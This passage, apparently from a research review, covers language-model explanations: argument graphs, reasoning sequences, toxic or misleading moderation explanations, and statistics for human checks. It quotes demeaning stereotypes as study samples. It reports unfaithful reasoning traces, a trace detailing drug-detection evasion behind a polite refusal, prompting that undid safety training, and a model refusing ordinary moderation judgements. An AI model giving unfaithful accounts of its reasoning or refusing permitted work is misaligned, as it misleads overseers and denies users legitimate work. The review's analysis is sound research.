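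This is impressive for so little work, but the test cases made it easier. The 360 patients were every possible combination of five characteristics, and a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus. Among real patients, one correction would probably help a smaller share, and a mistaken correction could do harm just as widely. Someone also chose the new radiotherapy strengths to get the right result. They explain how the system now calculates its score, but they are not independent evidence about the treatment.

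Larger graphs can also count the same reason twice if the language model restates it in different words. When a claim has several supporters, the formula combines their strengths as 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, so two supporters that each have a strength of 0.6 together count as 0.84.

### How much do the arguments decide?

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) compared several of these designs using newer models. One task was to judge whether each of 2,186 statements about the outcomes of debates and discussions was true. An example is the statement that the petitioner won a case in the US Supreme Court. The paper's own design, Qnt-Arg, has DeepSeek-V4-Flash write an argument from the viewpoint of each speaker, then a second layer of arguments about the first. The starting strength of the statement being judged comes from Perplexity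 Decider, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method, neutral start | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked directly | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral start | 74.8% |
| Perplexity Decider, asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, starting from Perplexity Decider's estimate | 78.4% |

The full system was the most accurate, but it improved on its own starting estimate by only 1.4 percentage points. Where Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Han and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on those cases by 0.63 points, which implies there were about 1,270 of them. The arguments therefore changed the verdict in fewer than 5% of these cases. In the rest, a reader of the graph would see a detailed debate that did not change the verdict.

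The formula seems useful. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached its own verdict from the same arguments, strengths and starting estimate. An explicit calculation also lets researchers test what each argument contributed. In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the formula raised the starting estimate of 0.385 to a final strength of 0.526, which correctly predicted the winner. When Han and colleagues switched off two rebuttals, the final strength fell to 0.492 and the prediction became wrong.

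Calculating the verdict from an argument graph worked badly for fact-checking. ArgRAG, an earlier system that builds its graph from retrieved passages, was right on 62.3% of claims from one dataset when it had ten passages for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 78.0% when it read the same passages without a graph. The most accurate method, at 80.5%, used a graph only to mark which passages survived contradiction by more credible ones, and left the verdict to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In about 82% of cases every passage survived, and the system did not use the graph. This design gives up the guarantee that made argument graphs attractive, because the language model can disregard the graph.

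### A shared reasoning sequence

A language model can also work from a structure that comes before both its answer and its explanation. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five small open models to do this on three tasks, including mortgage decisions by an invented decision tree. The model first writes a compressed reasoning sequence, such as "1,0,0,0,1". The first digit here means the loan is more than 79% of the property's value, the next three give the results of tests on income, age and debts, and the last means the lender issues the mortgage. The model then uses the sequence to answer or to explain, depending on the command it receives. It does the two separately, so it can't adapt the explanation to an answer it has already given.

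Cahlik and colleagues measured how often the answer and the explanation stated the same outcome. They trained the same models without the reasoning sequence for comparison, and tested each on 200 new cases per task.

| Task and measure | Without the sequence | With the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages: answer and explanation agree | 82.0% to 87.5% | 100% |
| Mortgages: correct answers | 81.0% to 86.5% | 97.0% to 100% |
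| Numerical decision tree: answer and explanation agree | 43.5% to 50.5% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Numerical decision tree: correct answers | 45.0% to 52.0% | 71.5% to 87.5% |
| Numerical decision tree: explanations with the correct outcome | 97.5% to 99.5% | 71.5% to 87.5% |

On the numerical task, the explanations were less accurate with the sequence because they repeated the mistakes behind the answer. Without it, the models' one-step answers were no better than guesses, but the models worked through the tree in detail as they wrote the explanation and nearly always reached the correct outcome there. The less accurate explanations are more useful to someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, because an explanation of a wrong answer should contain the error that caused it.

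An answer and an explanation can agree on the outcome for different reasons, so Cahlik and colleagues looked further at Llama 3 8B. All seven steps in its explanations matched those in the reasoning sequence. When they flipped steps in the sequence at random, almost all the changes appeared in both the answer and the explanation. This is an intervention test, like the ones for self-explanations, and it's good evidence that the sequence controlled both outputs.

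However, each model had trained on 2,000 examples of one narrow task. When the general-purpose reasoning models in Young's experiment mentioned a hint in their traces, they often left it out of their final answers. A shared sequence may therefore not be enough without training the model to follow it.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Freedman and colleagues compare an argument graph to a decision tree, whose rules are a faithful explanation of its output. Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from such graphs as "faithful by construction". This is correct for the step from the graph to the verdict, because the formula uses only the strengths and links in the graph and anyone can repeat the calculation.

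The claim doesn't extend to how the language model chose the arguments and their strengths. When GPT-3.5 was asked which candidate was better qualified to be a nurse, it changed its preference after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. If the method had to answer the same question, the model might assign the argument "this candidate is compassionate" a strength of 0.8 for a woman and 0.6 for a man. The graph would explain both verdicts exactly, but gender would not appear in it. This can't happen with a decision tree, because the same test applies to everyone.

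An intervention test could detect the problem by changing only the gender and checking whether the strengths also change. None of the three argument-graph studies reports such a test, and only two studies in the table measured any kind of faithfulness directly.

| Study | Kind of faithfulness measured | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Du | Text faithfulness of the reasoning to the documents | Accuracy, readers' preferences |
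| Chen and colleagues | None directly; people and GPT-4 Turbo rated the explanations | Accuracy |
| Rajpurohit and Patel | None | Ranking quality, surface features of the text |
| Freedman and colleagues | None | Accuracy |
| Dejl and colleagues | None | Match with treatment labels, cost |
| Han and colleagues | None | Accuracy |
| Cahlik and colleagues | Process faithfulness, through agreement and altered reasoning | Accuracy |

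ArgEval narrows the gap by fixing each argument's strength before it processes any patient's description. Nobody knows why the model gave an argument 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the number is the same for every patient the argument applies to. The model can still treat patients differently when it extracts facts from their descriptions, and a doctor can check those facts against the patient's notes. The 360 test descriptions already include the patient's sex, which should make no difference to the treatment, so comparing patients who differ only in sex would show whether it affects the scores.

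## When are generated explanations toxic or misleading, and does structure help?

An argument graph can contain a bias in its numbers that readers won't notice. An explanation's wording can also do harm, by demeaning people or leading readers to the wrong verdict. Much of the research on this concerns content moderation, where a model has to explain why a post is or isn't hateful.

One test post reads "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound". Here are three possible explanations of it.

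| Explanation | Toxic or misleading? |
|---|---|
| Women don't have the mind for science. | Toxic, because it demeans women |
| The post is sexist because it implies that women don't belong in science. | Neither, although it has to state a stereotype |
| The post isn't toxic, because it only gives a historical perspective on science. | Misleading, because it is polite but wrong |

The explanation about history is close to one that Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote and that Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. The post doesn't mention history. A toxicity classifier, which scores how offensive a text is, would probably rate this explanation as the safest of the three. It might also penalise the explanation that criticises the stereotype as well as the one that endorses it, because the two explanations use much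 the same words. A toxicity score therefore can't identify a good explanation by itself.

Some researchers use "toxic" to mean harmful to accuracy rather than offensive. In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) call a chain of thought toxic if a model answers a question correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after reasoning step by step. In one of their examples, a model is asked what kind of status the bald eagle has. It answers "protection" when asked directly, but "america" after reasoning that the eagle is a symbol of America.

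### Does step-by-step reasoning bring out stereotypes?

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt often improved GPT-3's answers. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, found that it could also make them more harmful. They used three sets of questions about social groups for which the right answer was always some version of "unknown". One question described a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families and asked which had more than one wife. They also generated 200 harmful questions, such as how to bully someone, and judged by hand whether each reply encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

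| GPT-3 version | "Unknown" answers: average change with step-by-step prompt | Harmful behaviour discouraged: direct prompt | Harmful behaviour discouraged: step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | −11 points | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | −17.5 points | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 points | 78% | 25% |

OpenAI had trained the newest version to refuse most harmful requests, but adding a one-sentence step-by-step prompt undid most of that training. The same version did slightly better on the stereotype questions with that prompt, so the prompt's harmful effect already varied by task in 2022.

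Shaikh and colleagues also read a sample of cases in which step-by-step reasoning had changed text-davinci-002's answer from unbiased to biased. In 37% of the stereotype cases, the reasoning contained a stereotyped hallucination. For example, one question gave two sentences about an American soldier recovering in hospital, identical except that one named him "Mike" and the other "Chen Lang", and asked which was more accurate. The model wrote that the text showed Mike to be American but gave no information about Chen Lang's nationality.

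GPT-3 is out of date, and later research doesn't support a general rule. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found the opposite effect on BBQ, one of the same three question sets. When the text didn't settle the answer, a small DeepSeek-R1 model was right 84.3% of the time with reasoning and 26.1% without it. Part of the gap may be because the model had learned to reason before answering and does badly when it can't.

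*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. On prompts likely to provoke offensive text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and 41.9% for models that learned by imitating written reasoning. Instructing the imitation-trained models to avoid toxic content lowered their score only to 40.9%. However, these models also refused to answer 82.7% of simple moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. This suggests that the training had damaged them in general, so their toxicity may have little to do with reasoning itself.

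Larger commercial models seem to be safer. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), turning reasoning on had mixed effects on harmful output for most models, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 safer in most categories. The GPT-5 models were also safer than most others.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, weigh a request in their reasoning before deciding whether to refuse it. A simple classifier could predict refusal from the model's hidden state before any visible reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing scores 50%). Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. The reasoning often appeared to change direction, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already almost fixed.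 An explanation taken from such reasoning would be plausible but would describe deliberation that mostly hadn't happened.

The trace can also be more harmful than the answer. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B received a request about evading drug detection. Its reasoning described detailed ways to do it, but its final answer was a polite refusal. Kini and colleagues scored only final answers, so their method would count this reply as harmless. A system that shows users the reasoning as an explanation has to check both the reasoning and the answer.

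### How explanations change people's verdicts

Polite explanations can mislead people even when no classifier flags them. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured this with 2,400 people in the United States. They chose 100 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled hateful or not hateful, half of them with a split vote. They had GPT-3 explain both why each tweet was hateful and why it wasn't, so every tweet had at least one explanation that argued for the wrong verdict.

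Some participants saw only a tweet. Others saw it with one explanation, with both explanations side by side, or with a description of its context. Three people rated each combination from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled non-hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
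| Both of these | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both of these, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |

The short explanations for the wrong verdict reversed the order of the two groups. Non-hateful tweets scored 3.64 with an explanation of why they were hateful, while hateful tweets scored 3.57 with an explanation of why they weren't.

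Participants also rated the quality of the explanations from 1 to 5. For hateful tweets, they found the short explanation for the correct verdict more persuasive than the one for the wrong verdict (3.60 against 2.33). For non-hateful tweets, they found the explanation for the wrong verdict more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03) and more logical. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the non-hateful tweets contained slurs, which makes it hard to write a convincing defence of them. A moderator who relies on persuasive explanations may therefore remove tweets that aren't hateful.

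One tweet suggested that someone should "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's tweets. GPT-3 generated an explanation that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology, although the tweet calls for banning Nazis. When prompted for neutral context, GPT-3 generated a description of a recent controversy over Twitter's bans, which the tweet doesn't mention. Participants rated this context 4.0 for informativeness, and their hatefulness ratings for the tweet were 3, 4 and 3, compared with 2, 2 and 4 from people who saw only the tweet.

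Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure probably overstates the effect. For each tweet, they compared the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation with that of three others who didn't, and counted the tweet as misjudged if the verdicts differed. With tweets this ambiguous, two groups of three would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence, and several are too large to attribute to chance.

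Showing people both explanations kept the averages close to those of people who saw no explanation. Individual verdicts still changed, though less often with the step-by-step pairs. But those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them never scrolled to the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that people who read only the first explanation, which argued that the tweet was hateful, were more likely to be misled.

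### Do models stand by their own reasons?

GPT-3 generated arguments for whichever verdict the prompt named. Mothilal and colleagues instead let each model choose its own verdict, then tested whether its responses stayed consistent with its stated reasons. They used three Llama models and Ministral 8B, all from 2024, and 1,024 texts from each of five datasets.

The model first judges whether a text is toxic and lists reasons that should together be enough to justify the verdict. It then receives the text and its full list in a new prompt, with no memory of its earlier reply, and must decide whether the verdict needs any additional reason. Llama 3.3 70B answered that none was needed in 89% to 98% of cases when it could look for further reasons only in the text. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer in 46% to 62%, but it usually added more reasons anyway. Ministral gave it only three times across all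 the datasets.

Further prompts test the reasons individually. If the model classified a text as toxic, each prompt gives it one of the reasons, and it should answer that no other is needed, because a single slur or threat is enough to make a text toxic. If it classified the text as non-toxic, each prompt lists all the reasons but one, and it should answer that another is needed, because a non-toxic text has to be free of every kind of harm.

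| Model | Toxic texts: accepted one reason as enough | Non-toxic texts: asked for another reason when one was missing | Toxic texts: irrelevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% to 3% | 5% to 7% | 60% to 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% to 81% | 12% to 28% | 0% to 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% to 30% | 1% to 9% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 44% to 73% | 51% to 61% |

The irrelevant replies are clear failures. When asked whether another reason was needed, the models often repeated that the text was toxic and listed more reasons. Ministral's replies called for more reasons whatever its verdict, so its high score on non-toxic texts isn't a real success either.

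The other failures are less convincing, because the standard is debatable. For example, Llama 3.3 70B judged a film summary in which Indiana Jones fights Nazis to be non-toxic. It gave three reasons, including that the Nazis are the villains and that the tone suits an adventure film. Without the remark about tone, the other two reasons still seem to be enough, so a model that treats them as sufficient may be right. Similarly, an aggressive tone may support a verdict of toxicity without justifying it alone.

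Like the input-output tests that Parcalabescu and Frank criticise, this one measures consistency, not process faithfulness. Some models also refuse to give any explanation for the kind of posts where moderators need one most. Llama 3.1 8B refused for about 3% of the texts, in one case on the grounds that it could not "generate text that is toxic", although the prompt only asked it to judge a post.

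### Graph facts or toxicity labels?

One way to keep such explanations on target is to give the model a structure that describes the post. Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds in *Tox-BART*. They trained BART, a small language model from 2019, to state the stereotype behind indirectly hateful posts. Some versions also received 20 facts from a knowledge graph such as ConceptNet. Others received simple toxicity signals, which were either six labels from a classifier, such as "threat" or "insult", or human annotations already in the dataset.

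The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches explanations written by people.

| Added to the post | SBIC dataset | LatentHatred dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2 | 38.4 |
| 20 most relevant ConceptNet facts | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| 20 least relevant facts | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| 20 random facts | 69.7 | 48.3 |
| Classifier's toxicity labels | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Human annotations | 69.9 | 47.7 |

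Random facts worked slightly better than relevant ones on both datasets. The facts raised the score on LatentHatred, but their content can't be the reason if random facts raised it too. This resembles Li and Du's experiment, in which bare pairs of names helped GPT-3.5 almost as much as real triples. Yadav and colleagues repeated the comparison with StereoKG, a graph of stereotypes collected from Twitter and Reddit. Relevant entries did better than random ones on SBIC but not on LatentHatred.

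Even the "most relevant" facts were poor, so this result doesn't show that good facts are useless. Two people rated how well the top ConceptNet facts could explain the stereotype in 20 LatentHatred posts, and their averages were 0.2 and 0.3 on a five-point scale. StereoKG's entries did better, averaging 2.35 and 1.15. Indirect hate often doesn't name its target, so searching for the words in a post is unlikely to find the right facts.

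Yadav and colleagues conclude that toxicity signals outperform graph facts, but their results support this only weakly. The classifier's labels did worse than the graph facts on both datasets. Only the human annotations did about as well as the facts, and these can include the group that the post targets, which is part of the explanation the model is supposed to generate. For a new post, someone would have to supply that information first.

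The score can rise even when the structure is wrong. When Yadav and colleagues reversed the classifier's label for severe toxicity, so that mild posts counted as severe, the SBIC score rose from 64.9 to 74.6, higher than any score in the table. They suggest that the false label led the model to state stereotypes more openly, as the human-written explanations do.

For the same reason, they treat a higher toxicity score as better. On 17 posts, a toxicity classifier gave the explanations from their model, Tox-BART, an average of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5's. One post was a joke implying that black people steal. GPT-3.5 explained it as "Racist stereotype about black people", while Tox-BART wrote that black people are thieves. A moderator learns more from the second explanation because it includes the specific accusation. Twenty evaluators rated Tox-BART's explanations as more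 specific and found that they identified the target group more often, at 0.78 against 0.49 out of 1.

This argument makes sense for moderators, and Yadav and colleagues intend the text only for them. But Tox-BART generates the stereotype as a statement of fact, without words such as "the post implies that". If the same sentence reached the person who wrote the post or the people the post targets, it would itself be a slur.

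A high toxicity score also doesn't mean that the model found the right stereotype. For the post "Oh, you mean you're Chinese, right?", Tox-BART wrote that Asian people are not smart, which nothing in the post suggests. It explained a joke about survivors of the Sandy Hook school shooting as a claim about paedophiles. Both explanations are hallucinations, but they still score well because they are toxic.

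### A dictionary of derogatory terms

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) uses a structure that people can inspect more easily. Its dictionaries of derogatory terms, built from Wiktionary, contain 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings and the kind of group it targets, and links to its source.

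A program looks for these terms in a post, and a language model uses each term's entry to decide which meaning applies. For instance, one Greek word can be an insult to gay men but can also mean "sister". Separately, the model looks for attacks on a group that use no listed term. If either method finds hate speech, the system flags the post and explains why. If both do, the model merges the two explanations.

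The dictionary improved detection. The F1 score, which combines missed posts and false alarms, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 in English, from 0.91 to 0.93 in French and from 0.81 to 0.83 in Greek with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model. The system also used smaller Llama-based models, which improved most in French, from 0.67 to 0.81, and did not improve in English.

Eighteen annotators with experience of online safety work rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness and correctness.

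| Language | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 3.92 |
| French | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Greek | 3.35 | 3.19 |

The English and French ratings are good, but they don't show that the dictionary improved the explanations. The annotators rated only the full system, not a version without the dictionary.

Most complaints were about irrelevant information or excessive length, but some annotators wrote that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. Liartis and colleagues connect this with the system's tendency to flag posts too readily, and found that explanations of wrongly flagged posts tended to add material to justify the decision. About a quarter of the Greek posts that Claude flagged were not hateful, according to the annotators. An explanation of such a post has to exaggerate because there is no hate speech to describe, but judging by the GPT-3 survey,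 it may still persuade a moderator.

The dictionary can also contain errors. Claude wrote the descriptions, and two legal experts checked all the Greek entries but only a tenth of the English and French ones. They were satisfied with over 90% of what they checked, and most of the rest needed only minor corrections. If the sample is representative, up to about 350 of the unchecked English entries need some correction.

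One recurring fault involves slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, as some trans people have done. Wiktionary can be slow to reflect such changes, so some descriptions treated friendly uses as insults. Liartis and colleagues corrected descriptions where they could and told the model to allow for reclaimed terms, but they also told it to use the description's phrasing in its explanation. If an outdated description remains, the model could classify a trans person's own word for themselves as hate speech and give them an accurate summary of that description as the reason.

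### What a structure can prevent

Suppose a platform stores a record of each flagged post before a model explains the decision. For the post about science, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "quotation": "science is a male endeavor",
  "target": "women",
  "implied_claim": "women do not belong in science",
  "rule": "no claims that a group is inferior"
}
```

A program can check that the quotation appears word for word in the post, as ABDA-NL does with legal sources, and that the rule exists. It can then compare the finished explanation with the record and reject any quotation or target that the record doesn't contain. This is necessary because a model can add details to a correct structure, as GPT-4o mini did when it brought pupils' health into its SHAP narratives. The field "implied_claim" also marks the stereotype as the post's claim, so the explanation can name it without endorsing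 it.

The program can't check whether the post implies that claim. If a model fills in the record, it may make the same mistake it would have made in the text. A record for the Sandy Hook joke could list "children" as the target and pass every check. It might help to also store the best argument against the verdict, since people in the GPT-3 survey who saw both sides gave ratings close to those of people who saw neither. None of these studies tested this with a structured record.

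A program also can't detect a harmful premise in the structure. StereoKG stores stereotypes in the same form that ConceptNet uses for facts. If a model received a stereotype as background knowledge and repeated it exactly, its explanation would be faithful to the structure and still demean people. Similarly, if the bank's tree tested an applicant's religion, a polite and accurate letter would give an unacceptable reason for the refusal, but it would at least reveal the test, so the applicant could challenge it. An outdated dictionary entry is harder to notice because it reads like neutral information about a word. Correcting it requires someone who knows how people use the word now.

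## How are explanations checked by hand, and how reliable are the checks?

A program can confirm that a figure or quotation appears in the symbolic structure, but a person has to read the text to judge whether a post implies that women don't belong in science, or whether a refusal letter has split one joint condition into two separate ones. Researchers organise these manual checks in four main ways, which detect different failures.

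| Design | Example with the bank's letter | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert marks each statement against the structure | Compare every claim with the decision path | Text faithfulness | A wrong path, unless the expert also checks it against the bank's records |
| Annotators rate whole explanations | Give the letter 4 out of 5 for clarity | Plausibility | A small error in a good letter |
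| Readers choose between two explanations | Pick the more helpful of two letters | Which letter is more plausible | Any error that readers don't notice |
| Readers predict what the system does next | Guess whether the tree would accept the applicant with debts of €9,000 | Whether the text conveys how the system behaves, which is indirect evidence of process faithfulness | False details that don't affect the guess |

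### One label for a whole text hides errors

Asking annotators whether a whole text is faithful is cheaper than having them check every statement, but people tend to forgive isolated errors. Researchers usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (*Averaging Bias*, 2026) tested whether people apply this rule. They took four collections of summaries that people had labelled as wholes and had five open language models judge each sentence separately. For a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence, the strict rule gives 0, while averaging the sentence scores gives 0.67. On two of the collections, people's labels followed the average more closely than the strict rule, whichever model judged the sentences. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

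The five models misjudged 10% to 29% of sentences, so a person also reviewed some summaries that people had passed but all five models had flagged. Of 78 sentences that every model had flagged, 61 were unfaithful. Some errors were only stray website text, but others were invented content or wrong names. Zhang, Feng and Zhou also found that people missed errors within sentences, passing sentences in which one claim had no support. Checkers should therefore split a text into claims, not just sentences.

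### A protocol for checking statements

Suppose the bank's letter reads: "Your yearly income of €27,000 is below €30,000, and your debts of €16,000 are above €10,000. Your credit history is also too short, which is typical of careless people." An annotator with the decision path would label it like this:

| Statement | Label | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Your yearly income is €27,000 | Supported | No |
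| This is below €30,000 | Supported | No |
| Your debts are €16,000 | Contradicted | No |
| They are above €10,000 | Supported | No |
| Your short credit history was a reason for the refusal | Unsupported | No |
| A short credit history is typical of careless people | Unsupported | Yes |

Toxicity needs its own column because a statement can match the structure and still be demeaning. A workable procedure has seven steps:

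1. Decide what counts as the reference. If the path is a complete account of the decision, the credit-history claim is contradicted, not just unsupported.
2. Have one person split each text into statements, so that both annotators label the same list.
3. Label each statement as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and note which entry in the structure settles it.
4. Mark toxicity separately.
5. Go through the structure and note any reason that the text leaves out, since a list of statements can't reveal a missing one.
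6. Shuffle the texts and hide which method produced them. Annotators may still recognise a template by its wording.
7. Have two people label everything independently, calculate their agreement, and only then let them discuss the differences. A third person can decide where they still disagree.

The results should include both the share of supported statements and the share of texts in which every statement is supported. For example, half the statements in this letter are supported, but it counts as unfaithful on the second measure.

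*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests explanations of a model's inner workings, settles differences between its two annotators by keeping the lower score rather than by discussion. This avoids giving credit to a wrong explanation, but if one annotator mistakenly scores an explanation too low, the mistake counts against the system.

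### What does a clean sample rule out?

Suppose two careful annotators find no hallucinations in 30 letters. If the true rate is *p* and the letters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year would send about 950 with a hallucination.

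The upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, or 3% after 100 clean letters and 1% after 300.

Comparing two methods is also hard with so few texts. If one method produces no hallucinations in 30 explanations, the other has to produce them in at least six of 30 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Percentages from small samples are uncertain too. In the rescue-agent experiments, a score of 90% from 20 explanations is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

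Splitting the letters into statements doesn't solve this. Thirty letters with five statements each don't give 150 independent observations, because a model that misreads a path may get several statements wrong at once. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) allowed for a similar problem in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a study of sentences written from structured facts. They kept all the sentences based on the same facts together when they estimated the uncertainty of their averages.

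### When 94% agreement means little

Two annotators who rarely find a hallucination will agree most of the time even if they never find the same one. Here are invented labels for 100 statements:

| | B: hallucination | B: no hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hallucination** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **A: no hallucination** | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 94 of the 100 statements, a raw agreement of 94%. But they flagged seven statements between them and agreed on only one of those. If B had marked all 100 statements as fine without reading them, raw agreement would have risen to 96%.

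Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. Each annotator flags 4% of statements, so two people flagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.3%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.940 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor. If each annotator had flagged half the statements, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

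When hallucinations are rare, a single rating can change kappa a lot. If B had flagged one more of the statements that A flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators rated a language model's summaries of court judgments, calls kappa unstable and uninformative on its own when most items get the same rating. The paper's main table instead gives raw agreement and Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to be less sensitive to this problem.

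But AC2 can make agreement look better than it is. It was 0.93 for a criterion on which the annotators gave exactly the same score only 64.3% of the time, partly because it counts near misses as partial agreement. The unweighted version would be 0.94 for the invented labels above, even though the annotators shared only one flag. It is safest to publish the four counts, which let readers see how often the annotators found the same hallucination.

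### What annotators are usually asked

Many studies ask annotators for general ratings instead of labels for each statement. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) does this for DetoxLLM, a system that explains why a post is toxic and then rewrites it. The best version is a Llama 2 model trained on explanations that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. Two annotators graded its explanations of 100 toxic posts from A to D.

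| Criterion | Question | Rated A |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the explanation fit the post? | 86% |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it, for example, identify the toxic terms? | 69% |
| Convincingness | Would it persuade the writer to change the post? | 70% |

Convincingness is the same as plausibility, and nobody asked writers whether they would change anything. Comprehensiveness comes closest to checking content, but an explanation can identify every toxic term and still add a false claim about the post. None of the three criteria would reliably catch such a claim, and none addresses why the system rewrote the post as it did. Every post in the sample was toxic, so the check couldn't show whether the model wrongly reports toxicity in harmless posts.

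The annotators' agreement was 0.65, compared with 0.78 when they graded the explanations in the training data. The paper's main text doesn't name the coefficient. A kappa of 0.65 would be respectable, but raw agreement of 0.65 would mean that the annotators differed on about a third of the grades. The single figure also covers three criteria, and agreement can vary widely between criteria. In the study of circuit explanations, kappa between people and language-model judges ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 depending on the criterion.

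### Do readers notice hallucinations?

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested the rescue-agent explanations on 29 people, most of them university students. Each participant watched animations of the agents and answered questions about eight cases. In the prediction task, they guessed an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked any incorrect information and guessed again. The explanation came from one of four sources: a language model given the decision path, a language model given sampled moves, a template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

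People predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, with explanations based on sampled moves, or with the template. The paper's main text and appendix match the three odds ratios (14.2, 18.1 and 4.0) to the comparisons differently, so the size of each effect is unclear. In both, the odds ratio for the comparison with sampled moves is at least 14. An odds ratio of 14 would raise a 30% chance of a correct guess to about 86%.

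The comparison with no explanation is less reliable, because participants always guessed without an explanation first and may have benefited from a second look. The template did poorly even though it contained the same path and had no hallucinations. A long list of tests evidently helped people less than a short account of what the agent was trying to do.

The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the human expert's (*p* = 0.455), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two performed equally well. But the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it used only the 16 pairs of answers in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't. The *p*-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of at least 13 to 3 would have been significant.

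In a separate task, participants compared explanations in pairs, and their preferences didn't match the prediction results. They liked explanations based on sampled moves about as much as path-based ones, which were much better for prediction. They also clearly preferred the human expert's explanations. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation based on sampled moves didn't fit the agent's strategy, but accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent. This is good evidence that pairwise choices measure plausibility.

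Participants also marked errors in both tasks, but their marks were not significantly related to the hallucinations present. The odds of marking an error were 62% higher when there was one (odds ratio 1.62), but the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.26 to 10. Participants may therefore have been quite good at spotting hallucinations, or they may have been less likely to mark an error when there was one.

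Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. This may well be true, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment does show that nobody should assume readers will catch the errors. Anyone who builds a system that relies on readers to catch them should have to show that they can.

The hallucinations had no significant effect on predictions either. A false detail, such as rubble in an empty room, may not matter if the reader still learns that the agent is searching. But in a refusal letter, a false detail could lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem.

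A sample of 29 people can reveal a very large effect, like the one on prediction, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about people unlike the participants. Age and proficiency in English affected some of the results, so loan applicants might respond differently.

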